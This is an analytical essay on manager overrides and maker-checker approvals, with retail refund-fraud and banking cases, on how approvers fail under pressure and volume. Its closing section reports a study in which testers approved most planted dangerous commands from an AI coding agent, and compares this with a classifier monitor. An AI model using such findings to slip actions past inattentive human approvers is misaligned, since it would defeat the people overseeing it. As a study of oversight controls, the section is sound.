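# Manager Overrides and Maker-Checker Controls as Precedents for Approving AI Agents' Refunds

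## How a second approval works in shops and banks

A second approval is a control in which one person requests a transaction and it takes effect only if another person agrees. Shops use it when a customer wants something a cashier has no authority to give, such as a refund without a receipt. Banks use it for payments, loans and changes to customers' accounts. Businesses now also use it in customer service, where an AI agent (a system built on a language model that takes actions as well as writing text) can propose a refund for an employee to approve before the money moves.

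Concessions are things of value that a business gives up for a customer, including refunds, discounts, store credit, free items and waived fees. They suit a second approval because the business gives up money based on someone's account of events, such as a customer's claim that a kettle is faulty and was bought at the shop.

### A refund at the till

Suppose a customer returns a $40 kettle without a receipt. The cashier cannot find the sale, so they choose a refund without a receipt, scan the kettle and enter the amount. The till then prompts for a manager's code and stays locked until somebody with the right permission enters one or the cashier cancels. Retailers call this a manager override because the manager's code or login permits something that the cashier may not do alone.

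The manager walks over and has perhaps half a minute to look at the kettle, ask when the customer bought it, search for the sale by card number, or check that the shop stocks the model. The till requires none of these checks, only the code. Once it has the code, it releases the refund and logs it.

Commercial till software works much the same way. According to ROLLER's *Set up manager approval for POS actions*, a guide to a point-of-sale (till) system for ticketed venues, a restricted action brings up a prompt for a personal PIN. The PIN must belong to someone with approval rights, and the system records who approved the action and when. Managers and administrators have those rights by default, and a venue can also give a supervisor a narrower permission that covers only refunds and discounts. The guide mentions no field for recording the reason. Such a log is good evidence that somebody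 typed a particular manager's PIN at a particular time, but it doesn't show whether the manager inspected the returned item.

### A payment at a bank

Banks call the person who enters a payment the maker and the person who approves it the checker. Suppose a company instructs its bank to pay a supplier $25,000. The maker, typically a clerk in the operations department, copies the supplier's name, account number, amount, currency and payment date from the instruction into the payment system and submits the entry. The system holds the entry in a queue without sending any money. The checker logs in separately, opens the entry and compares it with the company's instruction. If the two match, the checker approves the entry and the system sends the payment. If they don't, the checker rejects the entry and it goes back to the maker for correction. A well-built system refuses an approval from the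 login that made the entry.

A second approval follows the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve an action. When a bank requires three, usually for large sums, its staff call this "six eyes".

Bank supervisors include the rule in their internal control requirements. A typical example, the Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* (2018), spells out "four-eyes" as segregation of duties (no one person handles a transaction from start to finish), cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. It also requires banks to set limits on who may approve what, and to separate the people who bring in business from those who make payments and those who reconcile the accounts afterwards. The wording follows, almost line for line, the *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2012) of the Basel Committee, which sets international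 standards for national supervisors. Reconciliation gives the bank another chance to catch a mistaken payment after the checker has approved it, because someone other than the maker and checker compares what left the bank with what should have left it.

A manager override resembles maker-checker, but a bank's system checks whether the second login differs from the first, while a till checks whether the login has enough authority. A manager who is serving customers already has that authority. Shops use overrides for exceptions, and the manager approves them at the counter with the customer and the goods in view. A bank can require a checker's approval for every payment of a given type, and the checker sees documents but never meets the payee.

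### Four kinds of bad request

Some requests that should be rejected are honest mistakes. A cashier types $400 for a $40 kettle, or refunds the full price of something the customer bought at half price. A bank clerk swaps two digits of an account number. Because nobody is hiding anything, the approver need only compare the entry with the goods or the original instruction. But approvers may not make that comparison, even when the sum is large. In 2020 Citibank mistakenly sent nearly $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon after three people had approved the transfer.

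In other cases the requester is honest but has been deceived. The customer's box may hold a brick, a counterfeit, or a kettle just taken from the shop's own shelf. *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), a report by the National Retail Federation, the main US retail trade body, and Happy Returns, a company that processes returns, found that among surveyed retailers that track such tricks, 71% saw an increase in overstated quantities, 65% in empty boxes and 64% in decoy items. The deception can also come by telephone, as when a caller claims to work at head office and talks a cashier into loading gift cards. Howland (2026), in *NRF finds shoplifting stabilizing as online fraud grows*, reported that phone and gift card scams were among the top concerns of loss prevention specialists at more than 60 large retailers. An approver who only listens to the cashier won't notice anything wrong, because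 the cashier believes the story. The approver has to check the evidence, for instance by opening the box and comparing the serial number, or by ringing head office on a number they already have.

A dishonest requester may invent a refund when there is no customer at all. For example, a cashier enters a refund for a kettle that nobody brought back and takes $40 from the drawer. The usual cash count will not reveal the theft. If the drawer began the day with $200 and took in $1,000, it should hold $1,200, but the false refund lowers the expected figure to $1,160, which is exactly what the drawer holds after the theft. The auditors Kelly and Yang, writing in 2019, advised managers to worry when a till is out by more than 0.2% of the day's takings, or $10 on $5,000, but here the difference is zero. A second person could notice that there is no customer or kettle, or, over some weeks, that one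 cashier processes far more refunds than anyone else. The next stock count should also come up one kettle short.

A false refund looks more convincing when a friend of the cashier plays the customer, because the manager sees a real person with a plausible story and perhaps a real kettle to return. Retailers call it sweethearting when staff give friends or acquaintances unauthorised free or discounted goods. Security Management's *Hello Sweetheart*, a 2023 magazine article on theft by staff, listed passing goods to friends and other outsiders among the methods that retailers reported most often, along with refund fraud (obtaining a refund that is not owed).

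A second approval is weakest when the requester and the approver act together. The approver will not object and the log entry looks like any other, so the fraud has to be discovered from outside the pair, through a colleague's tip, a stock count or a review of the logs. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, analyses 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. Among the cases of till fraud through false refunds and voided sales, 52% involved more than one culprit. Some of those partners will have been customers or fellow cashiers rather than approving managers; ACFE does not separate them. Across all types of fraud, the median loss was $55,000 with one culprit, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups find it easier to get around controls, but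 bigger thefts may also need more people.

### Catching and deterring

A second approval can catch a bad request or deter people from making one because they expect to be caught. Each request caught at the counter leaves a refusal as evidence, but there is no trace when a cashier thinks about a false refund and decides against it.

A second approval can deter theft even if it catches few false refunds. Suppose a cashier stands to gain $40 from a false refund and, if caught, loses a job worth $2,000 to them. If the probability of being caught is *p*, the expected gain is 40(1 − *p*) and the expected cost is 2,000*p*. The cost exceeds the gain once *p* exceeds 40/2,040, or just under 2%. An approver who spots one false refund in fifty might therefore deter this cashier, even though the refunds they catch save the shop almost nothing. People who steal may not reason in expected values, and they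 act on the chance of being caught that they believe in, which can be much higher or lower than the true one. That belief depends on whether staff see managers checking refunds and on what happened to the last person caught.

Deterrence also prevents only some bad requests. It can discourage a dishonest cashier, or an outside fraudster who knows that the shop opens returned boxes, but it cannot prevent typing errors or requests from a cashier who believes a lie.

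Approval records are hard to interpret on their own. If a shop's managers approved all 600 of last month's overrides, the staff may be honest, the managers may have deterred them from making improper requests, or the managers may be rubber-stamping (approving requests without examining them). Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as re-examining a sample of approved refunds afterwards.

Survey evidence on controls does not show how much of the benefit comes from deterrence. ACFE argues that efforts to detect fraud raise the perceived chance of discovery and may deter it. In its data, employers with regular management review had a median loss of $84,000 per fraud, against $186,000 at employers without it, and found the fraud after 10 months rather than 18. But management review is broader than approving refunds at a till, and the comparison covers only detected frauds, so it leaves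 out any that were deterred. Employers with management review also tend to have other controls. Among employers with 100 or more staff, 79% have management review, against 41% of smaller ones, and the larger employers are also more likely to have every other control in the survey.

### How the step becomes empty

All of this assumes that two people take part. Ordinary shortcuts can remove one of them while the till goes on showing its prompt.

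The simplest way a second approval fails is through a shared code. A manager who is tired of crossing a busy shop floor may tell a trusted cashier the code, and the cashier can then both request and approve refunds. Nobody else examines these refunds, and the cashier has no reason to expect that anyone will, so the approval no longer catches or deters improper ones. The log also becomes misleading evidence because it attributes the cashier's approvals to the manager. Personal PINs, such as those ROLLER uses, prevent this only if managers keep them private.

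A manager who works a till can approve their own refunds with a single login. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Customer Refunds and Incomplete Sales Transactions* illustrates this with a training scenario for US Defense Department auditors, so the sums are not audit findings. In the scenario, an auditor visits a commissary, a grocery shop for service members and their families, where managers work the tills when cashiers are ill or the shop is busy. One manager gives a customer a refund without asking for the travel orders that store policy requires. The auditor then checks six months of records and finds that the same manager processed and approved $3,000 of refunds for himself. Each refund had the manager approval that store policy required, but nobody above him reviewed refunds periodically, so nobody noticed the pattern.

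Another manager in the scenario steals without using the refund function. When a customer goes out to fetch a chequebook, he suspends the half-finished sale, rings up the remaining groceries separately and never completes the first part. The till records no sale for that part, and the cash count balances. The auditor estimates that he could have taken $15,000 in three months, five times the refund total in half the time. Suspending a sale needed no approval, because an approval rule covers only the actions it lists.

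Software can weaken the approval step without anyone at the shop intending it. Microsoft's *AX for Retail 2012*, a post for developers who customise the company's till software, describes a till that stops ordinary staff giving a discount of more than 5%. To exceed the limit legitimately, the cashier had to suspend the sale, have a manager log in and add the discount, and then resume the sale. The post shows how to replace this with a pop-up window in which a manager logs on and the discount goes through. It also states two drawbacks. The program could not identify the manager who had logged on, and it did not check that manager's own limit, so a manager with authority for 10% could approve a 50% discount. A refund approved through the same window would have had the same gaps. A shop could not use the approval to trace a careless or dishonest manager, and managers who understood this had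 less to fear from approving badly.

In ROLLER's system, a venue turns the PIN requirement for refunds on or off for all its tills at once, but sets the requirement for custom discounts on each till. It can therefore require approval for a custom discount at one till and not at the next.

ACFE's investigators named the main weakness behind each fraud they reported. The most common was a lack of controls (33%), followed by "override" of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%). "Override" here means getting round a control, which is close to the opposite of a manager override at a till, although using a borrowed manager's code is both. Kelly and Yang likewise concluded that the controls inside a till system are not enough without management procedures and cameras.

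### What returns and refund fraud cost

NRF and Happy Returns projected that US shoppers would return goods worth $849.9 billion in 2025, or 15.8% of retail sales; for online sales the rate was 19.3%. They put the fraudulent share at 9% of returns. That would be about $76 billion, assuming a fraudulent return is worth as much as an average one. The inputs are also uncertain, because they come from a survey in August and September 2025 of 358 people who work in e-commerce at US merchants with revenue of at least $500 million, which excludes small shops. The survey asked roughly what percentage of their returns was fraudulent, leaving out "bracketing" (buying several sizes to send most of them back) and "wardrobing" (wearing something once and returning it). The 9% is the average answer among merchants that track fraud. Happy Returns also sells services that it promotes as a way to prevent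 return fraud.

The direction of change since then is clearer than its size. A separate federation study, published in July 2026, found shoplifting down and fraud up, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study* (2026). Happy Returns, quoted by NRF (2026), attributes nearly one in five fraudulent orders to organised networks, based on its own data for 2026.

The 9% is of little use for estimating fraud by cashiers, because the returns survey defines return fraud as something a customer does. For staff, the best recent source is ACFE. It found till fraud through false refunds and voids in 62 of its 2,402 cases, or 3%, and in 11% of the retail cases. The median loss was $14,000, the lowest of any type of theft in the study, and the typical scheme ran for 12 months. ACFE collected these cases in an online survey between July and September 2025, asking each examiner to describe the single largest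 case they had investigated since January 2024. That method leaves out most small thefts, since a few hundred dollars from a till will rarely be an examiner's largest case. Average losses are much smaller in surveys that count ordinary incidents. Security Management gives an average of $2,180 per investigated case of staff theft in the federation's survey for 2022, and $1,137 in another survey of retailers for the same year.

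ACFE's better-known claim, that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud, is the examiners' estimate, not a measurement. Kelly and Yang's even rougher estimate, based on several years of work with clients in Britain, the United States and Australia, is that about 3% of staff who take payments find ways to steal. None of these sources includes data on how many of the bad refunds a manager had approved.

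## Pressure on the approver from customers, friends and colleagues

A manager called to the till for an override decides in front of the people who want a yes: the waiting customer and the cashier who asked for the override. A queue may also be forming. A bank's checker usually works out of the customer's sight, but may have to refuse a colleague who is senior or who earns the bank a great deal of money. Approval logs record the decision but not any argument before it, so evidence on how approvers behave under pressure is patchy. For refunds, the fullest account comes from a retailer that tightened its rules and then saw how thieves and its own managers responded.

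### A stricter refund rule at Coles Myer

In the early 1990s, some Australian shops paid cash for returned goods without asking for a receipt. Challinger (1996), in *Refund fraud in retail stores*, explains that this attracted professional thieves because a fence (a dealer in stolen goods) or a buyer in a pub would pay them 20% or 30% of an item's value, while a refund counter paid all of it. Amateurs claimed such refunds too. One 17-year-old took goods straight from a department store's shelves to its cashiers 17 times and received A$1,282. Some magistrates blamed the shops. In the state of Victoria, one refused to order a 19-year-old woman to repay about A$7,000 to a department store because the store had made the fraud far too easy.

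Challinger, a former academic criminologist, worked in loss prevention at Coles Myer, then Australia's leading retailer, with more than 1,700 outlets. On 1 March 1994 the company introduced a single refund rule for all its stores. Any dissatisfied customer could still exchange the goods or have a credit voucher. To get money back, the customer needed a valid receipt, and the store would give cash only if the customer had paid in cash. Refunds now involved less paperwork for honest customers who kept their receipts. Store managers could still make exceptions, such as refunding a regular customer who had lost the receipt if a salesperson remembered the purchase from the day before.

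To judge the rule's effect, Challinger collected figures on detected refund fraud from 500 supermarkets, 391 discount stores and 70 department stores. In the peak months these stores had caught around 600 fraudsters, with losses running to six figures. After the rule came in, detected fraud fell markedly, though it did not stop. Challinger withheld the exact losses as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot work out how much the rule saved.

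The study compares the same stores before and after the change, with no control group. Other Australian retailers were tightening up in the same period, following guidance that their industry council had issued in May 1993, and thieves may have been changing their habits anyway. The company supplied the data, and one of its employees analysed them. The figures count only the frauds that staff caught, and Challinger calls such counts "pretty poor" indicators of what actually goes on. The new rule could even have made fraud harder to catch, since a thief who presents a genuine receipt looks like any other customer. The value of soiled and damaged stock that the stores wrote off or marked down dropped considerably, and this measure does not depend on catching anyone. Challinger attributes the drop to customers no longer returning goods they had damaged themselves. That is a different abuse from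 refunding stolen goods, but the drop does suggest that the stores were applying the rule.

Fraudsters soon found ways round it. Many bought an item, then stole an identical one and returned it with the genuine receipt. If the cashier handed the receipt back unmarked, they could reuse it at the company's other stores until somebody marked or kept it. Others picked up receipts from shopping trolleys or the pavement outside, stole the items listed and asked for cash refunds. Some forged receipts, or defaced them so that the cashier could not tell how the original buyer had paid. Others used no receipt. They claimed to have paid by credit card, had the refund credited to the card and then asked the card company to pay out the balance.

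Thieves with no receipt could get only a voucher, so they sold their vouchers at a discount in pubs, to pawnbrokers and to shoppers in the stores. Some stores responded by issuing vouchers in two colours. Customers with a cash receipt got a green voucher, which worked like cash in the store, while those without one got a red voucher, which bought only goods and gave no change in cash. Fraudsters then offered red vouchers to other customers at a discount. Giving vouchers instead of cash still reduced what a stolen item was worth to thieves, but as more vouchers circulated, a forged one became less likely to attract attention.

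A manager at the counter has little chance of spotting a reused receipt. The US chain Target gave every sale its own identifier and recorded refunds against it, so that customers could not claim the same refund twice. Dayton Hudson, Target's owner, credited the system with raising its sales by two percentage points. Retailers subtract refunds from sales, so part of that rise could be the refunds that the system stopped.

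But better records do not help if staff do not look at them. Over eight weeks in early 1995, a woman visited three Coles Myer discount stores near her home ten times, returning computer games and toys without a receipt. She collected A$2,849 in cash, almost a year after the rule had supposedly ended such refunds. The stores' merchandise records showed that none of them had sold those games in that period. She had taken them from her husband's small shop. Challinger thinks the sum would have been smaller if staff had been more vigilant.

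### Customers who shout

Some staff paid out because the customer frightened or embarrassed them. According to Challinger, fraudsters knew that store managers had discretion over refunds and cared about the atmosphere in their shops, so some were deliberately loud and aggressive to try to get cash without proof of purchase. Challinger doesn't count how often this worked, but indicates that it worked more often than it should have. Staff also gave vouchers to people without receipts when they would never have considered giving them the same value in cash, and were sometimes especially willing to do so if the person was aggressive. Giving a voucher may have felt like an easy way to end a row, but the company still had to honour it.

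The most telling evidence comes from two of the company's discount stores, which were close together and had roughly the same refund rate before the rule. Afterwards the rate rose greatly at one store and fell by a similar amount at the other. Local staff put this down to the manager at the store with the higher rate, who was known as "an easy touch". Challinger argues that professional fraudsters avoid stores where getting a refund is a struggle and keep going back to a manager who gives in quickly. If so, the strict manager had mostly moved the fraud to the other store, and the company as a whole was no better off. However, this is only one pair of stores, with no published figures, and refund rates include honest refunds as well as false ones.

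Aggression towards shop staff is common and may be growing. *As retail workers brace for the silly season* (Osorio, 2025) cites an Australian union survey of more than 4,600 retail and fast-food workers, 87% of whom had experienced verbal abuse from customers in 2023. That share had hardly changed since 2016, but the proportion of abused workers who faced it at least monthly had risen from 54% to 76% in two years. In the United States, according to Fast Company Middle East, 53% of 21,000 frontline workers surveyed in 2025 had recently dealt with abusive, threatening or unruly customers. In a survey by Arizona State University, 43% of customers said they had raised their voice to show displeasure, up from 35% in 2015. None of these figures separates incidents over refunds from other incidents.

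Angry customers get more money from some people and less from others. Glikson, Rees and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, asked business students to play a bank employee and decide how much to pay a customer who had complained in writing about a commission. Half of them read a version with exclamation marks and "How dare you!" added. Students in Israel offered an average of $132 to the calmer customer and $259 to the angrier one, while students in Singapore offered $218 and $76.

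The researchers attribute the difference to power distance, meaning how far people accept inequalities of rank, which is low in Israel and high in Singapore. They found the same split among 131 MBA students in the United States, whose attitudes to rank they had measured beforehand. Students with low power distance paid the angrier customer more because they saw the anger as a threat, while those with high power distance paid less because they thought the anger inappropriate.

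If angry customers get more money because they seem threatening, removing the threat should remove that advantage. In their last experiment, Glikson and colleagues told 65 service workers that customers could not harm staff at their firm. These workers had low power distance on average, yet they gave the angrier customer $20.62 and the calmer one $27.72. This is encouraging for firms that want approvers to resist pressure, but every participant received the reassurance, so there was no comparison group. The complaint was also about a $30 overdraft fee, a much smaller matter than the commission in the earlier experiments. The customer's anger came in a few lines of text, which put far less pressure on a person than someone shouting across a counter.

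Some firms' own procedures rewarded customers for shouting. SHRM, the US association for human resources staff, reports how managers at the sports retailer Dick's used to handle conflicts with customers. They apologised whether or not the shop had done anything wrong, took the employee out of the situation and did whatever they could to please the customer. Dick's changed its training after employees complained. The trade publication CCW Digital describes a similar habit in call centres, where many customers ask for a supervisor as soon as an agent refuses them. It advises firms to make sure that supervisors and agents can offer exactly the same things, and to let agents pay whatever the firm would eventually be willing to pay. This is commentary with no data behind it, but the reasoning is sound, because a customer who gets what they want from the manager after the cashier refuses learns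 to ask for the manager next time.

Overruling staff in front of an abusive customer can also damage their trust in the manager. In *Let me speak to your manager!*, a doctoral thesis based on a field study and an experiment, Reid (2025) found that employees trusted a manager more if the manager was loyal to them when a customer mistreated them. They were then more helpful to the manager and to later customers. The effect was weaker the more loyalty the manager showed to the customer. This gives managers a good reason to support a cashier who has refused a refund. It could also make it awkward to turn down a cashier who asks for one, and a second approval works as a check only if the manager is willing to refuse.

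Firms can also try to reduce the abuse itself. QUT (2025), the Australian university that led a study of personalised "under badges" for shop staff, says the badges significantly reduce verbal abuse and cost less than 50 cents each. Osorio, one of the researchers, says more cautiously that they seem to reduce customers' intention to abuse workers.

### Friends, and the scores they give

Friends of the staff can get favours without confronting anyone. *Service Sweethearting* (Brady, Voorhees and Brusco, 2012) surveyed 171 service employees and 610 of their customers, linking each employee's behaviour to how that employee's customers felt about the firm. Features of the job, social motives and the way the firm paid its staff all encouraged sweethearting. Several measurable employee traits made it less frequent, and the paper suggests that firms could use these to identify risky job applicants.

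Sweethearting raised customers' satisfaction, loyalty and positive word of mouth by as much as 9%. Brady and colleagues found that customers' satisfaction with the individual employee accounted for all of the increase. The firm's free goods had therefore built loyalty to an employee it would not want to keep, and it could well lose that loyalty when the employee left.

A firm that rewards its managers for satisfaction scores therefore rewards them for leniency, even if unintentionally. Suppose a shop scores 80 out of 100 and its manager gets a bonus at 85. A rise of 9% would take the score to about 87. The manager could achieve that by improving the service, or by approving every doubtful refund and not asking about the friends who turn up at one particular till. The score would be the same either way. The firm watches that score closely but cannot easily see what the refunds cost, because,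 as Challinger points out, refund fraud has no line of its own in a retailer's accounts and appears only as slightly lower sales or slightly higher expenses.

Brady and colleagues studied the staff who give the discounts, not the managers who approve them, and 9% is the upper end of what they found. Applying their findings to the manager with the bonus is therefore an extrapolation. It is also hard to tell from a survey how much of the goodwill came before the free goods, since employees presumably favour customers who already like them.

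Managers can set an example of sweethearting. *An imitation game* (Ertz, Becker and colleagues, 2021) used a survey and an experiment to study supervisors who support their staff in ways that are disloyal to the firm, in effect sweethearting their own employees. Staff copied their supervisors by sweethearting customers, but the favours also gave staff a sense of belonging, which made them less likely to do so. A supervisor who has bent the rules for a cashier is also in a weak position to refuse the cashier a favour for a friend.

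Giving staff a financial reason to refuse refunds also causes problems. Challinger describes the US department store Nordstrom, where salespeople earned commission but lost it if the customer returned the item. This gives them a reason to look hard at every refund, including the honest ones. A customer with a faulty coat has to deal with someone who will lose money by agreeing that it is faulty.

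### Refusing a senior colleague

The approver at a till normally outranks the person asking, but in a bank a junior member of the operations staff may check the work of someone better paid and better connected.

Much of what bankers say about pressure on approvers is personal testimony. It can't be verified, but it describes things that leave no record. In *Human Element versus Internal Credit Controls*, O'Leary recalls turning down two successful property developers who wanted a performance letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if its customer fails to do the agreed work). The bank's loan policy did not allow it in the time available. On hearing of the refusal, an executive vice-president smiled faintly and said, "I'd have found a way to do that." O'Leary stuck to the refusal but took the remark, which would not have appeared in the loan file, as a hint that rules were there to be bent.

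O'Leary also describes the "hot shot" lender, who is charming to customers and influential with management but contemptuous of support staff. When such a lender needs a loan condition waived, the person in charge of the condition waives it and calls this good service, though the real reason is that refusing would have been unpleasant. O'Leary thinks this is easier in small banks, where people do several jobs, and wonders how an auditor could detect it. A lender can also get a loan through without confronting anybody, for example by inflating the borrower's credit rating.

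The *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, 2002) describes how a checker gave way at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). John Rusnak, a currency trader there, hid losses that had reached $691.2 million when the bank discovered them in February 2002. After a trader enters a deal, the back office, which processes trades, is supposed to confirm with the other party that the deal exists. Rusnak invented pairs of options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell currency at a fixed price). He would claim to have sold one option to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore and bought another from it for the same amount, so that no money needed to move. The option he had "sold" expired that day, and the one he had "bought" stayed on Allfirst's books as a valuable asset that concealed his losses.

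A call to the Asian bank would have exposed this, and Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade. The investigators concluded that Rusnak had been able "to bully or to cajole" the employee responsible into leaving some trades unconfirmed. He apparently argued that nobody needed to check trades in which no cash changed hands. Skipping the calls also suited the employee, who would otherwise have had to make them in the middle of the night. The employee said that they had agreed with more senior staff at a meeting in early 2000 to skip these confirmations. The investigators could not confirm this with anyone else said to have been there, and the practice had begun well before then.

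The rest of the back office could see what happened to people who objected. In spring 1999 back-office staff complained that they could not get confirmations for some of Rusnak's other trades. He berated them and, according to some documents from the time, threatened to have them fired. The head of the back office collected emails about his behaviour and took them to the treasurer, who ran the whole department. The treasurer called a meeting, asked everyone to treat each other with respect, and seems to have done little else. In about June 2000 the back office questioned another trade that had no confirmation. Rusnak produced one that gave the trade date as the day they asked, although the bank's records gave an earlier date, and management accepted it. Back-office staff believed that managers sided with traders because traders made the money. The investigators suggest that this lack of support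 may have led staff to regard confirmation as a pointless formality.

Rusnak's immediate superior, Bob Ray, also defended him whenever questions came up, and even tried to have the risk assessment staff send all their questions about Rusnak to Ray instead. The treasurer, who tended to defer to Ray, lived in the same town as Rusnak, went to the same church and served with him on a school board. Pay gave Rusnak's superiors only a limited reason to protect him. His own bonus was 30% of his net trading profits above five times his salary, but theirs depended on the profits of the whole bank, in which his trading was supposed to be a small item.

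The investigators put much of the blame on reporting lines, according to the report's conclusions, printed in The Irish Times' *Cronin was 'key weak link' in control process*. The traders and the staff who checked them all answered to the treasurer, who was responsible for both making profits and controlling risk. The investigators said the back office should have had a separate reporting line to the chief executive, for instance through the chief financial officer. Bank supervisors, including the UAE's, now commonly require such a separation. Many shops lack it, since the manager who approves refunds is usually also responsible for sales.

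Bullying was only one of several causes at Allfirst, and the investigators' report cannot show how much it contributed. The report also lists inexperience, poor training and some laziness among the control staff. The investigators had 30 days and no power to compel witnesses, and Rusnak refused to speak to them. They described their findings as preliminary.

National Australia Bank (NAB) had a similar scandal two years later, when its currency options traders lost A$360 million. According to Risk.net's *NAB releases Apra report*, the Australian regulator, APRA, found that the trading floor was dismissive of risk management and worked by the motto "profit is king". It also found that a regimented culture across the bank discouraged staff from taking problems to the board, and that there were gaps in the back office's checks. NAB's key executives and board members had already studied the Allfirst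 report, according to sources close to the bank quoted by Lawyers Weekly. The magazine also quotes a description of NAB's risk controls as "tripwires to be negotiated" rather than real limits on what traders could do.

### The case for saying yes

Approvers who give way are often right to do so. Challinger stresses that the vast majority of refund requests are legitimate, and cites a small 1972 study of 134 complaints at one American store. Ten were provable frauds, six more were suspected frauds, and 14 came from customers who had expected too much of the product. The other 104 had nothing obviously wrong with them. Shops also cannot always refuse. Australian law at the time, for example, required a refund for defective goods even if a sign in the shop said otherwise.

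The expected costs of a single refund also favour leniency. Suppose a customer with a $40 kettle and no receipt asks for cash, and refusing an honest customer would cost the shop $100 in future profit. If the probability that the claim is false is *q*, paying costs the shop 40*q* on average and refusing costs 100(1 − *q*), so paying is cheaper when *q* is below 100/140, or about 71%. Dayton Hudson conservatively estimated in 1992 that 9% of its refunds without receipts were fraudulent. At that rate, paying costs an average of $3.60 and refusing costs $91. Paying would still be slightly cheaper even if refusing an honest customer cost the shop only $5.

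A public refusal can lose a shop more than one customer's business. Challinger, whose job was to stop refund fraud, accepts that some fraudsters are so disruptive that other customers go elsewhere, and that a hard line can then lose the shop money. Washington State University's *Witnessing uncivil behavior* reports that when people saw an employee treat another customer badly, they were less hostile to the firm and less likely to take their business elsewhere if a manager stepped in and apologised, though they still punished the employee with lower tips. The study concerned rude service, and a polite refusal of a refund may not provoke the same reaction. It also leaves open whether a shop needs to hand over money as well as apologise.

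The University of Mississippi's *Is the Customer Always Right?* (2026) quotes the researcher Mahmoud Darrat as saying that one encounter with a belligerent customer can spoil the service that the next, perfectly pleasant customer receives. Staff may stop caring, take it out on somebody else or resign. A refund that gets the aggressive customer out of the shop quickly might limit this damage on the day, but it also gives that customer a reason to come back.

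The calculation for the kettle leaves out these return visits. It treats the chance of a false claim as fixed, but Coles Myer's two neighbouring stores suggest that it depends on what the manager did last time. If a thief who gets $40 once comes back every week and the manager keeps paying, the store loses $2,080 over a year. With a 9% chance that the customer at the counter is such a thief, saying yes now costs an average of about $187, roughly twice the cost of saying no. A manager can therefore make a series of decisions that each look sensible and still end up with the most refund fraud in the district.

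Managers can avoid some of this by offering something between cash and a flat refusal. Under the Coles Myer rule, an honest customer without a receipt could be refused cash but still left with a voucher or a replacement. A firm can also decide in advance to be generous to everybody. The US chain J.C. Penney once introduced a no-questions-asked return policy that covered even goods the customer had not bought there. Some loyal employees refused to apply it because they could see people cashing in goods they had never paid for. According to Challinger, they apparently accepted the policy once the company explained that it brought in more sales than it lost to abuse. Challinger still doubted that morale would hold up among staff who could see their employer losing money, and noted that shops with low morale tend to lose more stock.

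## What happens to approval when the requests pile up

An approver who is willing to refuse a bad request may still lack the time to recognise one. Someone who spends six hours a day reviewing has 108 seconds per request when there are 200 requests a day, but only about 11 seconds when there are 2,000.

In 108 seconds an approver can open the order, see how many refunds the customer has had this year and look at a photograph of the broken kettle, but in 11 seconds they can read only the amount and perhaps the start of the reason. Suppose a proper check takes 90 seconds, so that one person can check 240 requests a day. If 2,000 arrive, the approver can either check 12% of them and approve the other 1,760 unchecked, or spend about 11 seconds on each. Giving each request 108 seconds would take ten approvers.

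Examining 12% of requests may still deter a dishonest cashier, since a much smaller chance of being caught was enough to deter one in the earlier example. But most typing errors and customers' lies will go through unless the approver can tell at a glance which requests to open.

Requests also arrive unevenly. If 100 come in during the hour after lunch, an approver who spends 90 seconds on each needs two and a half hours to clear them. Customers complain about the wait, and the approver's boss can see the queue. Careless approvals cause no such complaints, and the boss will notice them only by checking the log and finding approvals a few seconds apart.

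Handling many requests can also make approvers less careful when they have enough time. After hundreds of harmless requests, an approver may say yes out of habit, with most of the 108 seconds unused. An employer can make this worse by judging approvers on how many requests they get through. Adding a second approver halves the first one's load, but that won't help if the first wasn't using the time they had, or if the fastest approver still gets the bonus.

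### Approving an AI agent's commands

The largest test of whether approvers look at what they approve comes from software development. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. Unless the user chooses otherwise, it has traditionally shown the user a command and asked for a yes or no before running it. Approving the wrong command can delete files or send confidential data to a stranger.

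Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. As with a shop's override log, a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, so to test for it the company needed a command that every reviewer ought to refuse.

A coding study hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

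Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, a classifier that decides whether to allow or block each command in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89%) and did no worse in long sessions.

The company also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

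| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A business that adds a tired reviewer after its software should not expect a much larger gain. A reviewer who saw only a handful of doubtful cases a day might check them more carefully, but the study did not test that.

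The 13.6% figure warrants caution. The company published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review badly. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could be harmed. A developer guarding an employer's customer database might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which would probably make most people more careful than usual.

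The drop from 17% to 5% looks like habit, and it is the best evidence here that long runs of approval make people less careful. But Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If people who click quickly got through more prompts, they may account for part of the drop. Habit formed during the session also can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command when it appeared early. They may have brought the habit from their own work, failed to understand the command, or trusted the agent not to ask for anything harmful.

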